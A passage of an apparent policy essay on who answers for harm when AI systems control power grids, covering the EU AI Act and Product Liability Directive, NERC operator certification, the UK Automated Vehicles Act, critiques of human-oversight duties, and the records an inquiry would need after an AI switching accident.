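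The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. In July 2026 legislators added that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

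This leaves it unclear whether some important systems count as safety components. An AI that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main clearly does. An AI that buys the cheapest reserve power has a commercial purpose, so it would qualify only if its failure could endanger someone. The Act's preamble adds to the doubt by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. A strict reading could include the alarm but exclude the controller that runs the plant. For AI in trains and other equipment under the EU's rail rules, the Act leaves most requirements to railway law.

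The provider of a high-risk system has to design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. The oversight measures it requires can include built-in limits that the AI can't override. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk.

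Serious incidents must be reported to the authorities. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", which a two-hour blackout may not be. The man's injury would probably count separately, since the definition of a serious incident also covers serious harm to health that an AI causes indirectly.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. If the coupler opened today, the grid company would answer to its energy regulator under existing rules, but neither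 it nor the vendor would have broken the Act's oversight requirements. Systems already in service when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some controllers may remain exempt for years.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

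If the vendor first sells its program in 2027, the injured man could claim compensation without proving that anyone had been careless. He would have to show that the program was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the vendor refused. It could also ease his burden of proof if technical complexity made that burden excessively difficult to meet. The vendor remains liable for defects it introduces through updates, including the update that caused the trouble here.

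The directive protects only individuals, and only against injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The supermarket could not use it to recover the value of its food, nor could the grid company use it to recover its own losses. The grid company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may limit the vendor's liability. National law determines what the grid company owes its customers, and some countries limit compensation for power cuts.

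Liability without fault also fills part of Matthias's gap. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But in most cases the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A vendor of a learned controller might try this defence. It should fail if a reasonable test could have revealed the behaviour, but courts have not yet decided how much testing is reasonable.

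### Certified people and registered companies

North American grid rules focus more on individual operators. NERC requires companies that direct the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time desks with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate, and these operators must pass an exam and continue their training. The companies must also act, or instruct others to act, to keep their part of the grid reliable. Recipients must follow these instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal.

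The grid company is responsible for complying with NERC's standards, and NERC registers it for each function it performs. In the United States, penalties for breaking a standard can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and the company pays them. A software vendor is usually not registered, so the grid company can't shift responsibility for a violation to the vendor by showing that the vendor's program made the choice.

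The rules make clear who is answerable under all three arrangements, but they are less help in establishing how much control the operator really has. A certificate shows that someone knows how to run a grid, but not that they understand a particular AI or have time to check it. The rules also don't require a certified operator to approve each automatic action, so a company could keep one at every desk and still give most of the switching to a program that none of them understands.

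### When the machine is driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves some responsibility for driving from the person in the driving seat to a company. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is answerable for the car's behaviour. It can lose its authorisation, and it commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information. The user still has duties such as insuring the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

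Under the British law, the user isn't responsible for the driving while the machine is in command. This reverses the reasoning of human-centred automation, in which people must be in command because they are responsible.

This protection applies only if the car is self-driving, meaning it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road, ready to intervene at once. If the car needs that supervision, the driver remains responsible. The same condition would be useful in control rooms. A company could relieve operators of responsibility for an AI's switching, but only after showing that safety didn't depend on them to catch its mistakes. If it counted operators as a safeguard when it applied for permission, it couldn't later cut staff on the grounds that the AI works independently.

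The law would be harder to copy for a grid. One company can usually answer for how a car drives, but a grid's AI combines a vendor's program with the grid company's limits, data and equipment. Regulators would probably have to make the infrastructure company the responsible entity and let it recover costs from vendors. Britain's rules for compensating victims would be easier to copy. Under an earlier law, the insurer first pays for injuries from a self-driving car and then seeks to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait while companies dispute who that was.

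### Whether oversight duties make weak systems look safe

Legal duties to provide human oversight may do harm if people can't perform it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to check algorithms used by public bodies. It concluded from research on such checks that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The policies then make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who are supposed to catch the errors.

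Green would place the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a public body would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that control rooms differ from welfare offices and courts. Operators train for years, work under written procedures and can often see the effect of an action within minutes. The AI Act also requires more than human oversight: providers must test high-risk systems, manage their risks and monitor them after sale. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues favour human control but share Green's concern, and they warn against using people as ethical or legal scapegoats.

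The reply shows that oversight can be worth having, but not that any particular operator can provide it. There is still little evidence on whether experienced crews catch an AI's mistakes when they are hard to notice, so Green's burden of proof seems right for infrastructure too. If a company tells its regulator that an operator will stop harmful switching, it should have to show how often operators did so in realistic tests, with the time and staff they have on an ordinary shift. Without that evidence, the regulator should assess the system as if the operator weren't there, and an inquiry should be slow to blame the operator for failing to prevent the harm.

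### Records that show who decided what

An inquiry can divide responsibility fairly only if it can find the decisions that people made before the shift as well as during it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want links in both directions. People who make a decision should know what the AI may do as a result, and anyone who investigates an outcome should be able to find the human decisions behind it. For the hybrid version of the switching accident, a company would need at least these records:

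| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each software version, its release notes, the tests repeated and who approved it | The vendor disclosed the change, and a named engineer installed it without repeating the switching tests |
| Age of the data behind each action | The list was 15 minutes old and lacked the outage |
| Who had authority over each coupler, to the second | The AI took over at 14:15, while the operator was preparing another remedy |
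| What was on the operator's screens, with alarms and calls | The outage was on a separate screen, and the operator was talking to the crew |
| Every deadline, limit and penalty, with its author and reason | A manager chose the takeover time, and nobody considered an operator who was halfway through a decision |
| Planned and actual staffing | One of two desks was empty |
| Warnings from staff, the vendor and other customers | An operator had complained about old data a week earlier |

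A control room usually logs an operator's actions to the second, while a manager's decision to leave a post unstaffed may be recorded only in an email. An investigator who relies on the best records will therefore find mostly operator errors. This can create a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for a wider failure, without anyone intending it. The company should record decisions about staffing, purchasing and updates as carefully as it records operators' actions.

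The company also needs its own copy of the records, because the vendor may have an interest in the outcome. All the clocks have to agree, or nobody can tell whether the operator cancelled before or after the AI acted. Six months of logs will often be too little. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a manufacturer can remain liable for ten years or longer. The company should keep everything connected with a harmful event for at least that long, along with the version of the AI that was running, so that experts can reproduce the decision.

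Each function the AI performs needs a named person who has the authority to suspend it and has signed a statement of what it may do, how it can fail and what evidence supports its use. A signature is worthless if the signatory can't explain the system, so the regulator should occasionally ask signatories to explain it. If nobody at the company or the vendor is willing to sign, the company has found a responsibility gap before an accident and should leave the function switched off.
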